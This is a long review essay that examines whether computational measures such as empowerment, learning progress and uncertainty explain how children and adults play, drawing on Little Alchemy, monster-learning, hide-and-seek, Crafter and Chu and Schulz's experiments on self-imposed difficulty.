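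Near the end of its twenty-second hour, another agent noticed that its earlier throws had scattered 25 blocks across a plain, and it named them the accidental stone forest. It knew that the island would soon reset. It wrote, "I want to feel it now", walked a route through the blocks, threw one into the sky and said goodbye. The walk couldn't have given it any lasting options, since the blocks were about to disappear, and it is hard to see what it could have learned. It may have been imitating the way people write about endings. But if a child had done the same on the last day of a holiday, most people wouldn't first explain it as learning progress or empowerment.

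## Do children and adults at play follow these measures?

With a full record of what a player did, researchers can check which measure, if any, would have predicted her next move. The island agents left such records, and people who play computer games leave millions of them. Psychologists have also built small games to test the measures, some simple enough for four-year-olds.

### Humans and aliens

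The largest test uses Little Alchemy 2, an online game whose players begin with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava and, much later, clay and life make a human. The game contains 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Players keep every element they make, and nobody pays them for making it. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 people, who tried about 4.7 million combinations. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements, but sixteen people made more than 10,000 attempts.

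The researchers define the empowerment of an element as the number of different elements it can help to make. A human leads to 83, among them love, a hacker and a ninja, while an alien leads only to a UFO. Combining life with clay therefore scores 83, and combining life with space scores 1. A rival measure, which they call uncertainty, favours elements that the player has rarely used:

U = √( ln T / (t + 1) )

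Here T is the number of attempts so far, and t is how many times the player has chosen the element. After 100 attempts, an element she has never chosen scores 2.15, and one she has chosen nine times scores 0.68.

Players don't know what each element leads to, but they can guess that a human will be more useful than an alien. To imitate such guesses, Brändle's team trained neural networks on the meanings of the words and on parts of the game. The team then compared each combination a player chose with a random available alternative. Both measures helped to predict the choice, with a coefficient (β) of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The positive coefficients mean that players favoured combinations with higher scores on each measure.

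When people stopped playing matters more for a theory of play. Players were more likely to carry on if their last two attempts had produced elements that led to many others (β = 0.41), but success in itself made them less likely to carry on (β = −0.31). Brändle and colleagues suggest that people like to finish on a success, so they leave soon after a discovery unless it opens up more. These players had chosen to play and could leave whenever they liked, so this is some of the best evidence that the prospect of more options keeps people playing.

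The evidence about which combinations players chose is weaker than it looks. A combination that fails produces nothing and therefore has no empowerment, so a player who only wanted her combinations to work would also tend to pick high-scoring pairs. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, matching each success with an alternative that would also have worked and each failure with one that would also have failed. Empowerment still predicted the choice, but with a coefficient of only 0.08. Another method of separating empowerment from success gave 0.12. These analyses calculated empowerment somewhat differently from the main one, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable with the main result. But with over four million attempts, even a tiny effect will be statistically significant, and much of the apparent desire for options may be a desire for the next combination to work.

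Brändle's team also built two smaller versions of the game. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 people played with ordinary names and pictures. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people played a game with the same structure, but with scrambled dots for pictures and made-up names such as Vode and Froint. The Tiny Alchemy players behaved much like the online players, with coefficients of 0.30 for empowerment and 0.09 for uncertainty. In Tiny Pixels the uncertainty coefficient was the same, but the effect of empowerment disappeared (β = −0.05). People also gave up sooner in Tiny Pixels, after 159 attempts on average, compared with 466 in Tiny Alchemy.

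The result shows that people pursue the options they can foresee, and that they foresee them by drawing on what they know about clay, life and aliens. Someone who can't tell what a Vode is can't know whether it leads to 83 things or to one, so the result doesn't show that people stop caring about options when things lose their meaning. The participants also earned ten cents for each new element, which makes Tiny Pixels more like piecework than play.

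### What the number 83 measures

Counting the elements that a human can help make is simpler than calculating empowerment as its inventors defined it. The count covers one element and includes combinations with elements the player may not yet have, whereas full empowerment covers the player's whole situation, takes a logarithm, and allows for noise.

The missing noise term doesn't matter, because combining the same two items in Little Alchemy always produces the same result. The missing logarithm doesn't change which choice scores higher. Suppose a player's next attempt has 100 possible results. If making a human adds 83 more, her empowerment rises from log₂ 100 to log₂ 183, a gain of 0.87 bits. If making an alien adds one, she gains about 0.01 bits.

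The count measures what a discovery adds, so it is closer to empowerment gain than to the empowerment a player already has. Players also never lose one element by making another, so the game can't show whether people would sit still to protect their options, as the empowerment agent did in the corridor.

Brändle's model also assumes that a player's guesses about the elements stay the same throughout the game. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) applies similar measures to language models playing Little Alchemy 2. In its version, an element's estimated empowerment rises when it helps to make something new and falls slightly when a combination fails. A measure that changes with experience might also suit a child, who has more to discover about what the elements do.

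### Children play the game differently

*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) compared children with adults in Little Alchemy. Children relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment pointed to a real difference in strategy and ruled out the explanation that children have different ideas about what clay or a human could become. The work was published as a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it isn't clear how large the gap is.

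This weakens the case for empowerment as a theory of play. If empowerment drove play, we would expect to see it most clearly in children, who play the most, but in this game its influence increases with age. A child who tries an alien with everything in her inventory, just because she hasn't used it yet, is playing at least as much as an adult who aims for the human.

It is harder to tell what the children were doing instead. The uncertainty formula uses only counts of past use, so it is nearly the same as the novelty reward that engineers give to robots. In the original study, Brändle's team also could not fully distinguish players who sought uncertainty from players who chose at random. Some of the children's apparent preference for uncertainty could therefore be a greater willingness to try things at random.

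*Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* separates novelty from uncertainty, which the alchemy formula combines. Its participants, who were of different ages, chose between options that varied in how new they were and how uncertain their rewards were. All ages favoured new options to a similar degree. Adults avoided uncertain rewards more than younger people did, and uncertainty had no effect on the children's choices. On that evidence, children may be indifferent to uncertainty rather than drawn to it.

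### Which monsters do people want to learn about?

Learning progress predicts instead that people will favour activities at which they are getting better. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 382 adults with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a flame, gave the answer. Another family added a feature that didn't matter, and a third required the player to combine two features. In the last family, the monsters' tastes were random, so nobody could learn them.

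After a short practice with each family, everyone had to complete 250 turns but could divide them as they liked. The researchers told about half of the participants to learn as much as possible for a test, and told the others only to do whatever they wished. The groups spent their time quite differently:

| Monster family | Share of turns, free to choose | Share of turns, preparing for a test |
|---|---|---|
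| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature plus a distraction | 21% | 19% |
| Two features combined | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

People facing a test spent the largest share of their time on the family that nobody could learn, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error would. People free to choose tended to prefer the family they found easiest.

Ten and colleagues then gave each family a value that changed from turn to turn:

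value = w₁ × (share of recent guesses correct) + w₂ × (recent change in that share)

The second term is learning progress, measured within the player's last 15 guesses about that family. With the two weights estimated for each person, using both terms predicted choices better than using either alone for 74% of those free to choose and 71% of those preparing for the test, so people's choices reflect how their performance is changing, even when nobody has asked them to learn.

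On average, people in both groups gave learning progress little weight when choosing a family (0.08 and 0.06 on a normalised scale), but the weight varied widely from person to person. Some people favoured families where their score was changing, and others avoided them. Of those who strongly favoured them, 64% learned all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families where their score was low.

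The participants who were free to choose were the closest this experiment came to people at play, and they tended to favour what they were already good at. This fits Piaget's view that children enjoy exercising an ability they have mastered. But the participants had to complete 250 turns, so they may have been saving effort rather than enjoying their skill, and the results fit either explanation.

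### Hide-and-seek at four

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, invited 102 children to play hide-and-seek on a large touchscreen and analysed the choices of 87. A child picked one of three characters, watched it disappear behind a hedge, and tapped where she thought it would come out. Each character came out at a random distance from its favourite spot, and that spot changed from time to time. The characters differed in how far they tended to stray from the spot and how often it changed. The children could switch characters at any time and received no reward for correct guesses. They played for about four minutes on average.

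Prediction error was the distance between the tap and the character, and learning progress was the fall in that distance from one turn to the next. A statistical model estimated how much progress a child could expect to make with each character. When children switched, they tended to choose characters they had played with less and characters with higher expected progress. The odds ratios were 1.34 for novelty and 1.42 for expected progress, where 1 would mean no effect. Prediction error made no clear difference. The evidence for novelty is solid, but the evidence for expected progress is weaker, because its range of plausible values, 1.02 to 1.99, only just excludes 1.

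The children's decisions to stay or leave are more puzzling. As a group, they did not get better at finding the characters, although some did. Those who improved tended to stay with a character while they were making progress, as the theory predicts. Those who didn't improve tended to stay with familiar characters, and they were *more* likely to leave a character when they were making progress. (One sentence in the paper's results states the reverse, but the sign of the coefficient and the discussion support this reading.) For a child who wasn't learning, "progress" may often have been a lucky guess after a bad one. Poli and colleagues suggest that familiar characters attracted some children because those children felt in control of them.

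They also left out 15 children who hadn't played enough with all three characters, because their model can't handle such sparse data. That is reasonable for a study of exploration, but it would exclude a child who played only with the one character she loved, and she might be the one who was playing in Piaget's sense.

Even younger children seem to take an interest in what they themselves can do. In *Are two-year-olds intrinsically motivated to explore their own competence?*, Fascendini, Zhao and Vélez had 49 two-year-olds play with a parent using pairs of toys, such as a lock with a key and a set of pompoms to move with a spoon. Parent and child took turns with one toy, but with the other the parent guided the child's hand, so the child couldn't tell whether she would have managed alone. When the experimenter then offered both toys for free play, 62% of the time children went first to the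 toy with which the parent had guided their hand.

This fits the idea that children seek gains in control, if finding out what they can already do counts as a gain. It also fits a simple preference for novelty, because the child had not yet had that toy to herself. To separate the two explanations, Fascendini and colleagues began another experiment with toys of different difficulty. Among the first 11 children, the preference was 60% for easy toys and 82% for harder ones. Novelty alone wouldn't explain that difference, but 11 children are too few to settle the question.

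### Is learning what makes a game fun?

All these studies infer what people like from what they do. In *Leveling up fun* (2025), Brändle, Wu and Schulz instead used players' votes to test Schmidhuber's idea that fun is learning progress. They collected about 1.8 million votes on player-designed levels from three video games: Robozzle, a programming puzzle; Trackmania, a racing game; and Super Mario Maker, in which the player runs and jumps past enemies.

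The theory predicts that people will like levels of medium difficulty best, since players can usually learn the most from them. In all three games, the votes broadly followed that pattern. The evidence from Robozzle is the weakest, because the players rated the difficulty themselves and may have called a level "medium" because they enjoyed it. In Super Mario Maker, the researchers could measure difficulty by the share of players who failed to finish.

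In Super Mario Maker, very easy levels were also more popular than slightly harder ones, perhaps because people enjoy winning. Learning progress doesn't predict this. Players also preferred levels that were about as hard as the designer's label had led them to expect. In a separate experiment, people exploring grids of hidden numbers spent longer on grids where they could learn more, but also on grids with higher numbers. Learning seems to be one source of fun among several. For example, a player who knows a track by heart may still enjoy a close race because she might lose.

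Control may be another source of enjoyment in play. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022) proposes that absorption in an activity depends on the mutual information between the ends a person wants and her means of reaching them. In five experiments, increasing this quantity increased flow, attention and enjoyment. This quantity closely resembles empowerment, but it includes only control over ends that the person wants. The results therefore give more support to models of agents that pursue goals than to models of agents that try to increase their options.

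### People and agents in the same world

In the Minecraft-like game Crafter, players gather wood and stone, build tools, eat, drink and fight off skeletons. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compares 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over with artificial agents whose rewards the researchers chose. The people watched a short video about the buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no score and no assigned goal.

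The researchers calculated three quantities from each person's record. Entropy measured how widely the player's time was spread over different situations. Information gain gave credit for trying an action in a given situation, but less each time. If the player had already tried it *N* times, one more try was worth

ln(N + 2) − ln(N + 1)

which is 0.69 for the first try, 0.41 for the second and 0.10 for the tenth. For empowerment, the team looked one action ahead and added up the scores of all situations. They estimated it from what the player had actually experienced, so an action she had never tried gave her no control. This brings the measure closer to a child's own knowledge than the original definition does.

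People with higher entropy and higher empowerment made more progress in the game, as measured by achievements such as building a pickaxe. Information gain was not associated with progress. Children matched adults on information gain but scored lower on the other two measures, which fits the finding that children in Little Alchemy try what they haven't tried and adults choose what leads further.

Some of these correlations are nearly true by construction. The empowerment total adds up every situation the player has learned to control, so a player who gets into more situations has more to add. The achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can bring about, so it would be surprising if someone made many such changes without scoring well on control.

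The artificial agents also show why a person's score on a measure is poor evidence of what she was after. Their motives are known, because one was rewarded for entropy, another for something like information gain, and a third for staying alive and unlocking achievements. The entropy agent had the lowest entropy of the three. The achievement agent ended up with about as much entropy and empowerment as the one rewarded for information gain, although its reward included neither.

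The players' spoken remarks may be a better guide. About one in five of the children's remarks to themselves expressed a goal, such as "I wanna get the tree", twice the proportion among adults. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often unlocked many more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is small, though, and a child who is doing well may have more goals to talk about. One remark is hard to reconcile with a drive for options: "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". Dying in Crafter empties a player's inventory and sends her to a new world. An agent might choose to die out of curiosity, but not if it were protecting its empowerment.

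When the researchers prepared the records, they also left out ordinary movement and kept only attempts to affect something. This makes sense for studying control, but it can leave out play. If a child spent five minutes running round a lake, the run would have added nothing to her measured empowerment.

### Machines for work and machines for play

Yiu and colleagues tested empowerment's two ingredients, control and variety, by separating them. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines with large, medium and small slots. An "elf boss" wanted stars, and a star dropped into a slot came out in a new size:

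| Machine | Size of the star that comes out | Empowerment over size |
|---|---|---|
| Control only | Always the same | 0 |
| Control and variety | Matches the slot | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Variety only | Random | 0 |

The participants then had to make things they hadn't seen the machines make. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new extra-small slot on the machine with both control and variety. Guessing between machines would give 33%. They also made hats of a given size and light bulbs of a given brightness more often than chance. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let participants control either the size or the brightness of a star and varied the other at random. Most participants of both ages picked the machine that controlled the feature they needed, so they had evidently noticed what each machine let them control.

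At the end of the first study, the experimenters asked participants which machine they would keep. If they had to "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the empowering machine, which offered both control and variety, and only 20% of children chose the random machine, which offered no control. If they could be "given more things to play with", 31% of children and 59% of adults chose the empowering machine, and both groups shifted towards the random one. The children's choices were then spread about evenly over the three machines.

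Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether empowerment matters more in work or in play, and it found that empowerment matters more in work. But the question about play asked about being given toys, and a child waiting for toys may reasonably prefer a machine that surprises her. She might choose differently if she were going to play with the machine itself. An even split could also mean that some children answered at random, although that wouldn't explain their clear preference when the question was about work. At the least, a reward for control can't fully explain the behavior of children who willingly choose a machine that doesn't respond to what they do.

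### Games with nothing to do but discover

When researchers build a game in which players can only make discoveries, they can learn how people discover things, but not how much of play consists of discovery. A Little Alchemy player who has made a human can only combine it with something else. In the monster game people can only guess, and in hide-and-seek the children can only guess or change characters. A four-year-old may have decided that the green character was the red one's baby and had to be found first, but the computer would have recorded only a tap.

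The measures are also hard to tell apart, because they tend to rise together. People usually improve quickly at an activity that is new to them, and a player who makes new things gains both variety and control. An experimenter could separate the measures, for example with a version of Little Alchemy in which making a human used up ten other elements. Players who wanted to keep their options open would then have a reason not to make one, and the experimenter could count how many held back.

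Even a measure that passed such a test would predict choices within a game without explaining why anyone plays it. Someone who knows chess, for example, can often predict a club player's next move without knowing why he spends every Sunday at the club. Ten and colleagues required their participants to finish 250 turns, and when a child in the hide-and-seek study wandered off, the experimenter asked whether the child wanted to play some more. The 29,493 players of the alchemy game chose to play, but the records begin with their first combination and don't show why they opened that game rather than another, or why they played at all.

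## Why do players make things harder for themselves?

In Little Alchemy, a player who wants to make a human can combine clay with life as soon as she has both. Most games forbid some of the easier ways to reach the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a runner may not cut across the grass to finish first.

*The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) defines playing a game, in short, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Every game, Suits argues, has a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole or a man lying on the floor for a count of ten. He calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. On his account, the rules that make a game what it is always forbid the most efficient means of reaching that goal and leave the players with worse ones. Boxing, for example, forbids shooting an opponent,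 though that would be the quickest way to put him on the floor. The players must also accept these rules, and their reason for accepting them must be that the activity couldn't exist without them.

He explains the players' attitude with a story about two travellers. Smith is on his way from A to C for a concert and wants to take the fastest route, through B, but learns that a rule forbids it. The rule is the only obstacle, so he draws up a petition against it and asks Jones, who is also going from A to C, to sign. Jones refuses because he is in a race. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there without going through B, and before Robinson does.

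Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* reduces Suits's definition to an attempt, unnecessary obstacles and voluntariness. Voluntariness is also Huizinga's first mark of play. But Suits was defining games, and much play falls outside his definition. The girl's blue row fits it fairly well, since she wants a long row but refuses a green marble that would make it longer. Her shoebox car fits badly, because she isn't trying to achieve any result that she could reach more efficiently another way.

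### What a rule does to the count

An option-counting measure can't easily explain why anyone would side with Jones. Suppose a boy standing in the second cell of the five-cell corridor decides that the middle cell is lava. His rule lets him reach only two cells within two steps, instead of four. If the measure counts only the moves he permits himself, his empowerment drops from 2 bits to 1. If it counts every move he can physically make, his empowerment stays at 2 bits, because the lava is imaginary. The rule either reduces his options or leaves them unchanged, so the measure never gives him a reason to adopt it.

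Counting options helps explain why rules can be too strict. Suits imagines a race whose rules forbid runners to leave the track but put the finishing line some distance away from it. Nobody can play that game, and counting the permitted moves would reveal the problem. But by the same measure, removing any rule would count as an improvement, even the rule that stops golfers from carrying the ball to the hole. Suits observes that people learning a difficult game often agree to relax the rules. If they relax all of them, however, there is no game left.

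Suits also gives defenders of option-counting their best argument. He thinks people play games to develop capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use. Someone who enjoys running in earnest can run for a bus, but only when she happens to be late. Suits points out that if she left home late on purpose, she would have invented a game. Nothing in ordinary life much resembles golf as a whole, so a good golf swing is a new ability, though it is useless elsewhere. The boy in the corridor may likewise learn to jump over the lava. A rule can therefore remove some options and lead players to develop others, and an agent rewarded for gains in empowerment would have a reason to take up golf.

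That is a better reason for learning a game than for continuing to play it. A golfer who has perfected her swing has that option whether or not she plays on Sunday, so it gives her no reason to go out. The argument also fails for games of pure chance. A child playing Snakes and Ladders makes no choices, so she can't control who wins, and since the dice are random, she can't learn to predict them either. Suits, whose own examples include Russian roulette, concedes that such games only nearly fit his definition because they require no skill. He suggests that they let bored people feel hope and fear.

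### Spirals, pencils and drawers

Suits argued from examples, mostly of adults playing established games. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) investigated whether young children also make things harder than necessary for themselves when they play.

Chu and Schulz's first experiment tested whether children treat wasted effort as a sign of play. Twenty-four children, aged five on average, saw three stories, each about two characters with the same errand. The experimenter said that one character would do what they were supposed to do and the other would play. In the first story, one character picked up sticks from the ground while the other jumped for sticks in a tree. In another, one ran straight to a box to fetch a key, and the other hopped round in circles. In the last, one had pressed a single lift button and the other had pressed all fifteen. When asked who was playing, 14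 children chose the inefficient character every time, and nine more did so in two of the three stories. Chu and Schulz regard this result as only suggestive, because the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching and the experimenter knew the expected answer.

The second experiment looked at what children did themselves. Thirty-eight four- and five-year-olds fetched pencils from one room and stickers from another. The pencil room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. In the sticker room, a box of stickers stood in the middle of a carpet, at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots joined by tape. Each child went to one room as a favour and to the other to play. For the favour, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers. For play, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child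 "play a game where you try to get" them.

When they were helping, 82% of the children chose the easy option, walking straight to the stickers or taking a pencil from the cup. When they were playing, 66% chose one that took more effort, jumping for a pencil on the wall, following the spiral, or hopping or tiptoeing to the box.

In the third experiment, Chu and Schulz had children search for things instead of fetching them. They ran it twice, each time with 40 four- and five-year-olds. In one task, a ball was either in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. In the other task, children looked for a button that played music on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. They first searched for a practical reason, because they needed the ball for a ramp toy or the music for a dancing puppet. Then they played hide-and-seek with the materials they hadn't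 yet used, and chose which drawers or toy to play with. In the original experiment, 60% chose the larger search space in play, compared with 23% in the practical search. In the repeat, the figures were 75% and 25%.

The results vary from task to task:

| Task | Costly choice | Helping | Playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Any detour or hopping | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils | Pencil from the wall | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
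| Drawers, original | Twelve drawers | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Drawers, repeat | Twelve drawers | 3 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Buttons, original | Eight buttons | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Buttons, repeat | Eight buttons | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Most of the children knew which search was easier. After they had chosen where to play, the experimenter asked which side would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the ball or the music, and about three quarters correctly named the smaller space. Even among those who had just chosen the larger one, 63% in the original experiment and 70% in the repeat answered correctly. But of the 29 three-year-olds in the repeat, most chose the larger space in both situations, and only 41% could identify the easier search. They may not have understood the difference in difficulty, or, as Chu and Schulz suggest, they may have been more inclined to treat everything as play.

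### Careful players

After making the task harder, the children went about it sensibly. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who didn't go directly to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. The other child left it for a few steps, then returned and completed two full rounds. Chu and Schulz could also track 22 children who needed more than one press to find the music on the eight-button toy, and 18 of them tried the buttons in order around the edge.

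Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational. Psychologists often describe a rational action *a* as one that maximises utility, meaning reward minus cost:

U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting the stickers adds 10 to a child's utility and each step subtracts 0.1. Walking straight to the box takes 3 steps and has a utility of 9.7, while the spiral takes 20 steps and has a utility of 8. A child who is helping should walk straight there. Now suppose she decides that the stickers count only if she reaches them by the spiral. The straight route now has a utility of -0.3, while the spiral still has a utility of 8, and stepping off it would spoil the attempt. She has changed what earns the reward, but she is still choosing the action with the highest utility.

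A theorist can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing a suitable reward. The children's neatness makes this description more than a trick, because a child who had stopped caring about efficiency would have had no reason to reach straight up or keep to the dots. But the formula doesn't explain why she would prefer the new reward to the old one, which a theory of play needs to do. The earlier work on invented games as programs says that a goal can include the way of reaching it, but that doesn't explain why anyone would want such a goal.

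### How much do the experiments prove?

The experimenter told the children to play, and in the fetching tasks she told them to play a game. The children may therefore have been showing that they knew what the word "game" means. Chu and Schulz reply that the children had to make up their own rules for each task. They also expect that children with complete freedom would have set themselves other kinds of goals that took extra effort, such as putting the stickers all over the room.

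*Explore, Exploit, Create* (Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for this. In the study, 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight played freely. Both groups invented many different goals and went to some trouble to reach them without any external reward. Nineteen children is a small sample for such a wide age range, but the result makes it less likely that the behaviour depends on being told to play a game.

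Helping and playing also differed in urgency. In the fetching tasks, an adult who said she needed a pencil was presumably waiting for it, while an adult with paperwork to do was in no hurry for the child to return. That would give children less reason to avoid a long route during play, though it wouldn't explain why so many preferred one. Chu and Schulz worried that children might be more efficient on someone else's behalf, so in the search tasks they used toys the children would enjoy. But the experimenter still asked the child to help her.

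The pencil task gives weak evidence on its own. Seven of 19 children took a pencil from the wall even when they were helping, and the difference between that and the 13 who did so at play could be due to chance. Pencils hanging on a painted tree may also be more interesting than pencils in a cup. In the original search experiment, the 60% figure for children at play is too close to half to show that they preferred the larger space, although it does show that they chose it more often than when they were helping.

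All the children were visiting one children's museum in an American city, where most visitors are white. Families who spend a day there may encourage play more than others do, and children may expect to play there. Chu and Schulz also provided the spiral and the high pencils, so the figures show how readily children take up a constraint when one is available, not how often they would invent one in an empty room. A few did add their own variations. One used a pencil to swat at another, one walked the spiral backwards, and six went round it twice. Another went round five times, at one point picking up the stickers and putting them back before setting off again.

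### In praise of foolish goals

People often pursue goals that serve no practical end and aren't good ways of getting information either. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that people might pursue such goals because even a foolish or unachievable goal contains structure that helps them think.

Chu and Schulz mention the goal of crossing the dining room without touching the floor. A child who is told to have good ideas about the dining room has nowhere to start and no way to recognise a good idea. But if she has to stay off the floor, she can start with the chairs, notice that the gap to the sideboard is too wide, and think of using a cushion as a stepping stone. She can reject most bad plans without trying them, because she knows what a plan has to achieve. Chu and colleagues argue that people can in this way arrive at ideas that go beyond what they already know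 or can observe. These ideas can also outlast the original motive, since other people can take up a plan without sharing it.

A practical goal would provide structure too. If the girl needs to get a marble out from under the fridge, she can test ideas about rulers and coat hangers just as well. Foolish goals presumably have the advantage that another one is always available, whereas useful problems of the right difficulty are scarce. Chu and Schulz similarly argue that rewards, even new information, are often hard to come by, but a person who can invent problems can always give herself something to work on.

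A goal can provide structure only if people don't drop it at the first difficulty. *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (Chu, 2023) describes experiments in which adults and children kept a goal they had chosen even when an easier one was available. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly) argues that this attachment, which often looks irrational, can save mental effort, protect a decision from distractions and keep people motivated when rewards are distant. The girl who removes the green marble is stubborn in the same way, since she could have avoided the extra work by changing her goal to a mixed row.

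Chu and Schulz suggest that play may therefore be rewarding because of the thinking it involves, whether or not the player learns anything. This explanation fits the dining room example better than the carpet example, because following a line of dots takes very little thought, and a fifth round can't take much more than the fourth. The child may have been timing herself or imagining a maze, but the experimenters could see only where she walked.

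Chu and Schulz also doubt that children simply enjoy difficulty, since few would choose to walk twice as far to the school bus. The tasks in their experiments were so easy that the only obvious way to change them was to make them harder, so the results can't distinguish a liking for difficulty from a liking for choosing one's own terms. They predict that children would run faster down a hallway for 30 "balloop points" than for a part needed to mend a toy, and that children asked to tidy away pencils would rather put them in a box with a hole in the bottom. They haven't tested either prediction, but in both, children would change what counts as a reward without making the task harder.

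### Could a harder task teach more?

A defender of curiosity rewards can reply that children take the harder route because it teaches them more. Chu and Schulz accept that much exploration follows this pattern. In experiments they describe, eleven-month-olds saw a toy apparently pass through a wall or float in the air. The babies tended to bang the toy that had passed through the wall and drop the one that had floated. This exploration stopped when researchers showed babies an explanation, such as an archway in the wall. Older children shake a box of marbles for longer when it is harder to tell from the sound what is inside. But Chu and Schulz expect that children left alone with the marbles would roll them across the table, arrange them in patterns, or put the box on top to make a car.

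Learning explains the search results very well, perhaps better than Chu and Schulz allow. In the practical search, the ball was equally likely to be on either side, so looking in the single drawer gave one bit of information. Looking in one of the twelve drawers had only a 1 in 24 chance of success and gave about 0.25 bits. In hide-and-seek, the child chose where to play. If she chose the single drawer, she would already know where the ball was, so finding it would give her no information. With twelve drawers, finding it would give her log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. An agent seeking information would therefore choose the single drawer when helping and the twelve when playing, as most of the children did. The same reasoning applies to the buttons, where the larger toy offers 3 bits in hide-and-seek and the smaller one only 1.

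Learning might also explain the choice of pencils. A child who isn't sure how high she can jump will find out by trying, and an agent rewarded for improving its skills would choose a pencil just beyond its reach.

The stickers are much harder to explain, because the box was in the middle of the carpet and the path was marked, so there was almost nothing to discover. A defender of the curiosity model can easily explain why children act differently when helping and when playing, since a task reward can outweigh curiosity while an adult is waiting and disappear when she isn't. But once that reward is gone, the child must still have something to learn. A five-year-old may still have something to learn about walking backwards, but the children who went round the spiral twice were probably not getting much better at following a line.

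### Does the harder task offer more options?

A preference for more options could also explain the children's searches. Twelve drawers give a child more to open than one, and eight buttons give her more to press than two. In the practical search, the wish to find the ball could outweigh this preference.

The number of options doesn't explain what children did in the other tasks. Every child could take a pencil from the cup or jump for one on the wall, so choosing to jump didn't give her more options. On the carpet, a child could already reach the stickers by any route, so the spiral gave her no new one. If she followed it strictly, she had only one permitted next dot at each step, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

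A reward for using options, such as the occupancy reward, does a little better because it explains why a child with nothing urgent to do would leave the shortest path. But it would also lead her to wander all over the carpet, since a path she makes up as she goes has more entropy than one marked out in tape. In fact, 11 of the 12 children who avoided the direct route stayed within a footstep of the spiral.

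### Training for the unexpected

Animals also make things harder for themselves when they play. Crows and primates deliberately balance on unstable branches, and patas monkeys turn somersaults. In *Mammalian play*, Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) call this self-handicapping. In their account, a playing animal switches rapidly between well-controlled movements, similar to those it uses outside play, and movements in which it relaxes its control or puts itself at a disadvantage, so it repeatedly falls over and recovers.

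They propose that this prepares mammals for accidents. An animal that has often lost its balance in play will have more ways of recovering when it slips during a real chase, and it will be less likely to panic. They derive 24 predictions from the idea and compare it with four other theories of play. They also distinguish play from exploration, although they think new or unpredictable things often prompt play. Pellis and colleagues (2014) develop the idea further in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*. They argue that play lets young animals experience a loss of control in a setting they find rewarding, and that this appears to train them for surprises later in life. They consider the evidence from several primates, including humans, consistent with this.

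The theory suggests a defence of empowerment that the earlier replies did not. An animal that briefly gives up control may gain more control over its lifetime, because it learns to recover from falls that an untrained animal could not. A measure of empowerment that looked far enough ahead could count that as a gain. The agents described earlier did not look nearly that far ahead, and the one that learned to recognise ice avoided it, whereas a young animal training for the unexpected should seek it out.

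The theory explains Chu and Schulz's results for hopping, walking backwards and perhaps jumping for pencils, which all put a child's balance at some risk. It doesn't explain the choice of twelve drawers, since searching them doesn't threaten a child's control of her body. It also doesn't explain walking forwards along the spiral. The theory predicts that the children who made their tasks harder would seek out some wobbling, but they were mostly very controlled, reaching straight up and keeping to the dots.

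Chu and Schulz think training of this kind can account for some costly play, but they doubt that it covers the variety of human play. The handicaps other animals adopt are closely tied to how their species moves and lives, whereas children also blow peas off a plate and push crayons into a vent, and adults compete for territory on a Go board. As play becomes more elaborate, it gets harder to identify an emergency it would prepare anyone for.

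### Exploring ways to explore

Chu and Schulz argue that learning and other familiar rewards can't account for distinctively human play, and they tentatively propose that its purpose is to help children find new ways of exploring. A child can use the methods of exploration she already knows, such as looking first where she is most likely to learn something. But if she only did that, she would never find out whether there were better methods. By taking on needless difficulties and pursuing arbitrary rewards, she tries out other methods and may come across things she wouldn't have known to look for.

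This still gives play an exploratory function, though at a higher level. The child on the spiral is exploring possible goals and rules rather than the carpet, and some of these may turn out to be worth adopting. An artificial agent could work the same way by making up reward functions, pursuing each for a while, and keeping those that led to surprising discoveries. Agent57 already does something similar on a very small scale by setting how much weight it gives to curiosity. Defenders of curiosity models could therefore accept all of Chu and Schulz's results and conclude that their models had rewarded curiosity about the wrong thing.

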